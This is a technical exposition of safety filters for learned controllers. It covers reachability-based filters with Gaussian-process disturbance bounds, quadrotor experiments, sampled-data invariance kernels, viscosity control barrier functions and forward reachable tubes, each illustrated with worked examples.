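Proving that a network is safe takes a lot of computation, and the proof must be redone whenever training changes the network. A *safety filter* removes the need for this proof. It lets the learned controller act freely while the state is well inside a safe set, and replaces its action near the edge. The engineer computes the set for the plant without assuming a particular controller, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what the network does.

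Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, use the simplest rule. If V(x) < 0, the plant receives the learned control. Otherwise it receives the u that minimises

max over d of ⟨∇V, f(x, u, d)⟩.

Suppose an untrained controller always returns u = 1/2 on the line without a disturbance. It drives the point to the right until the filter applies u = -1/2 at the edge of the kernel, x = 1/2. The velocity there is zero, so the point stays there and the filter never returns control to the controller. If the filter instead acts at the edge of the inner set [-0.4, 0.4], the override moves the point inwards at a speed of 0.1, and the controller regains control almost at once.

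The guarantee requires that the set lie inside the kernel and that the control be able to keep the state in that set. The model must be valid, with a disturbance bound that covers whatever the model leaves out. The filter must override the controller in time, and it needs the true state. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) relaxes the last condition for robots that have only noisy state estimates. It treats unexpected measurements as a bounded disturbance and adds a margin around the unsafe set that grows with the uncertainty in the estimate. A certified state is then safe with a probability chosen in advance.

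### From unknown dynamics to a disturbance bound

Fisac and colleagues treat the unknown part of the law of motion as a state-dependent disturbance d(x). They assume that its effect adds to that of the control, so Isaacs' condition holds and the filter doesn't need to measure d. If an interval D(x) contains d(x) at every state, a controller can keep the real plant safe from any state in the discriminating kernel for D(x). Widening the interval shrinks the kernel and leaves the controller fewer states to explore as it learns, but an interval that is too narrow may not contain d(x).

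They choose D(x) with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Subtracting the model's prediction from the measured rate of change gives a measurement of d. From such measurements, the Gaussian process gives a mean m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state, and σ(x) is smaller near the data. For 95% confidence,

D(x) = [m(x) - 1.96σ(x), m(x) + 1.96σ(x)].

The 95% applies to each state separately. If the errors at 25 boundary points were independent, the bound would hold at all of them with probability 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the real probability is higher, but still below 95%.

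The disturbance bound doesn't have to hold everywhere. Suppose a filter on the line assumes |d| ≤ 0.2 and uses the kernel [-0.3, 0.3]. If the real disturbance reaches 0.4 near the centre but stays within 0.2 at ±0.3, the override still works. If the bound fails at ±0.3 but holds at ±0.2, the control can still keep the point in [-0.2, 0.2], as long as the filter intervenes before the point leaves that interval.

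Fisac and colleagues prove in general that if the bound holds wherever V = -c, the safe control keeps the state in the set where V ≤ -c. Their proof assumes that the infinite-horizon V is Lipschitz, which is false on the line. The result doesn't need this assumption, because the set where V ≤ -c is the kernel of the smaller constraint set where h ≤ -c.

Ideally, the filter would intervene when the probability that the bound holds on at least one such level set falls too low. That probability is hard to compute, since the numerical methods Fisac and colleagues cite can handle only about 25 points at once. In flight they use a local test instead. The filter also overrides the learner when the latest measurements make it too unlikely that the bound holds at the current state. This limits the probability that V rises at that moment, but gives no guarantee for the rest of the flight.

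### What happened when the bound was wrong

Akametalu and colleagues published an early version of the method in *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (2014). The 2017 paper extends it and reports three experiments with small quadrotors. The state is the vehicle's altitude and vertical speed, and the vehicle must stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The kernels were computed with Mitchell's level-set toolbox, which does not guarantee inner approximations.

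In the first experiment, the filter used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² on the unexplained acceleration. The learner started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so the vehicle fell. The filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The filter kept intervening for a while, which slowed learning because the data no longer showed what the learner's own commands would do. After about 40 seconds the learner got the vehicle to climb, and after about 60 the vehicle was roughly following its target altitude.

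In the second experiment, the system replaced the fixed disturbance bound with a learned one after ten seconds of flight. There were too few data, and the new safe set was too large. The measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the learned bound, so the local test triggered the override several times, which kept the vehicle away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the system computed a smaller safe set, though still larger than the original, and the vehicle resumed its task without the local test triggering the override again.

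In the third, a fan on the floor produced a disturbance that exceeded the fixed bound of ±2 m/s². Without the local test, the quadrotor repeatedly struck the ground, even though the filter was still enforcing its computed kernel. With the test, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor away from the fan for the rest of the flight. The airflow grew stronger towards the floor, which provided some warning while the quadrotor could still climb, but a sudden gust might not provide that warning.

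Recomputing the set in the second experiment took about two seconds for two state variables. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) recomputes its set on a graphics processor at the rate of the control loop, so engineers don't need to know the disturbance model when they train the policy. The most direct test would compare this method with precomputed and neural safe sets on a robot whose disturbances change during a mission, but the paper leaves that for future work.

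For systems whose physics is hard to write down, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) formulates the safety game inside a learned model and calibrates the disturbance set from data. This extends earlier methods that train networks to approximate the value function and both players' policies. Such an approximation doesn't certify a safe set. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) places grid-based reachability at the opposite extreme from planners that adapt quickly but take little account of the robot's dynamics. According to the dissertation, learned filters come closest to combining adaptability with an account of the dynamics.

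### A controller that acts only at intervals

The override can also come too late. A digital controller measures the state every δ units of time and holds its control constant in between. Suppose δ = 0.1 on the line without a disturbance. At x = 0.49 the point is inside the kernel, so the simple filter lets the learner apply u = 1/2. By the next measurement the point is at 0.594, which is outside the kernel, and no control can keep it safe.

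The filter can prevent this by intervening earlier. Every permitted control is safe for a full period only when |x| ≤ e^(-0.1) - 1/2, or about 0.405. When |x| is between that bound and 1/2, only some controls are safe. At x = 0.45, for example, the filter can accept any permitted u up to about 0.025.

With a disturbance, the kernel itself may be too large for a digital controller. Let |d| ≤ 0.2, so that the continuous-time kernel is [-0.3, 0.3]. Over one period, the disturbance can spread the end position over a range of

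0.4(e^δ - 1).

This range must fit inside the kernel, whose length is 0.6, so the period δ can be at most ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Up to that limit, the controller can still guarantee safety from every state in the interval, but with any longer period it can't guarantee safety from any of them.

Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems*, construct a kernel for such controllers. They add the held control to the state, with u' = 0, and start with S = K. Each round has two steps:

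1. Find all pairs (x, u) for which the state stays in S for the whole period under every disturbance. This is a finite-horizon invariance kernel.
2. Keep every x that has at least one such u, and use the resulting set as the next S.

If S stops changing, the controller can keep the state in S forever. The pairs also show which controls the filter may accept at each state, like a regulation map for sampled control. A final calculation takes the worst case over both u and d for one period to find the states where the learner may apply any control.

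The result is always safe but may omit safe states, because the state must stay in S both at and between samples. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a point that falls at speed 1 through a Y-shaped corridor and can move sideways at up to the same speed. The arms slope at 45°, and the controller acts every two units of time. From a height of 4 in the right arm, the point can move left at full speed for two periods and then fall straight down the stem. From a height of 1, it hits a wall because it cannot change direction halfway through a period. The algorithm excludes the unsafe stretches of the arms, but each further round also excludes safe stretches higher up.

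They also tested a trolley whose motor pushes in a direction that depends on its position:

p' = v, v' = cos(2πp)u, |u| ≤ 1.

The best control changes sign every half unit of distance, so reacting late does harm. As δ rose from 0.1 to 1, the controllable part of the permitted region shrank. The program tried only seven values of u, which can make the set too small but not too large. However, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their level-set implementation doesn't preserve the guarantee of the abstract algorithm. They chose it for convenience and accuracy, and note that a sound viability algorithm could replace it. They also give an ellipsoidal version for linear systems. Kaynama's publication list includes a 2015 paper with Mitchell that allows for irregular sampling times.

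### Slowing down before the edge

A filter that waits for the boundary must intervene abruptly. A *control barrier function* makes it act gradually, by limiting how fast the state may approach the edge. Let B be a differentiable function that is negative inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. B is a control barrier function if, wherever B(x) < 0, some permitted u satisfies

⟨∇B, f(x, u)⟩ ≤ α(-B(x)),

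where α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(r) = γr with a constant γ > 0. The distance to zero, -B, then shrinks no faster than e^(-γt), so B never reaches zero. At each moment, the filter picks the control closest to the learner's that satisfies the inequality.

On the line, take B(x) = |x| - 1/2 and γ = 1. To the right of 0, the condition is u ≤ 1/2 - 2x, so the filter begins to restrict the learner as soon as the point leaves 0. At x = 0.3, it requires u ≤ -0.1. With γ = 9, the filter does not restrict the learner until x exceeds 0.4.

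This B has a kink at 0, so it doesn't meet the usual definition. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert, 2025) handles kinks the way viscosity solutions do. At each x where B(x) < 0, it requires the inequality to hold for the gradient at x of every smooth function that touches B from below there. In the example, every such gradient at 0 satisfies the inequality, because u = 0 makes the velocity zero.

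They prove that these *viscosity control barrier functions* are exactly the continuous functions that provide the barrier guarantee: from any state with B < 0, some control signal keeps B negative forever and prevents -B from shrinking faster than α allows. The limit on shrinking may have to be calculated from an initial value slightly smaller than the true -B, by a factor as close to 1 as one likes. The guarantee is stronger than invariance because it also limits how fast B can approach zero.

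The proof uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Starting from the function min{0, B}, Hirsch and colleagues compute a value function that gives later events more weight, the opposite of discounting. B is a viscosity control barrier function exactly when this value function is the same for every time horizon. Results about viscosity solutions therefore apply to these barrier functions. For example, the pointwise minimum of two barrier functions with the same α is also a barrier function, and it certifies the union of their safe sets, even if the union has corners.

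The theorem covers systems without a disturbance and sets where B is strictly negative. It doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz feedback rule that keeps the state in the set. For x' = u with only u = -1 and u = 1 permitted, B(x) = x² - 1 is a barrier function for the interval (-1, 1). The only Lipschitz feedback rules are the two constant ones, and both drive the state out of the interval.

### Starting from a set that is known to be safe

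The value function V for a viability kernel usually makes a poor barrier function. V is flat inside the kernel with an ordinary discount on h, and may be discontinuous at the kernel's boundary without a discount. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) add in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* that giving later events more weight may make V unbounded over an infinite horizon.

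Another approach starts from a set C that the engineer wants to include in the safe set, and considers where trajectories have been. The *inevitable forward reachable tube* of C contains the states that no trajectory can reach without having passed through C. If there is a disturbance, this must hold under the worst one, even if the control tries to avoid C. If the boundary of the tube is smooth, the tube is the smallest set containing C in which the control can keep the state.

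That may be far smaller than the kernel. On the line, the control can already hold the point in (-0.1, 0.1), so the tube of this interval is the interval itself. Smoothness also matters, because for the ordinary trolley, with v' = u, the tube of a disc has two corners through which trajectories escape whatever the control does.

The tube has its own value function, which discounts the distant past. This function is bounded and unique, and wherever it is differentiable it satisfies the barrier inequality with γ as the discount rate. Conversely, every smooth barrier function with α(r) = γr is the value function of such a problem on its own safe set. Choi and colleagues also prove that a smooth function can be a valid barrier function even if it satisfies the tube's Hamilton-Jacobi equation only as an inequality. Its safe set then contains the tube. If the safe set also lies inside K, it is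 an inner approximation of the viability kernel.

They trained a network to find such a function for the same system, requiring the safe set to contain a disc of radius 4 and lie within a disc of radius 9. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics card. The set is invariant only if every boundary point passes the normal test, and the learned function failed it by about 0.0002 at the worst point reported. The set is therefore close to invariant, but the training didn't produce a certificate.
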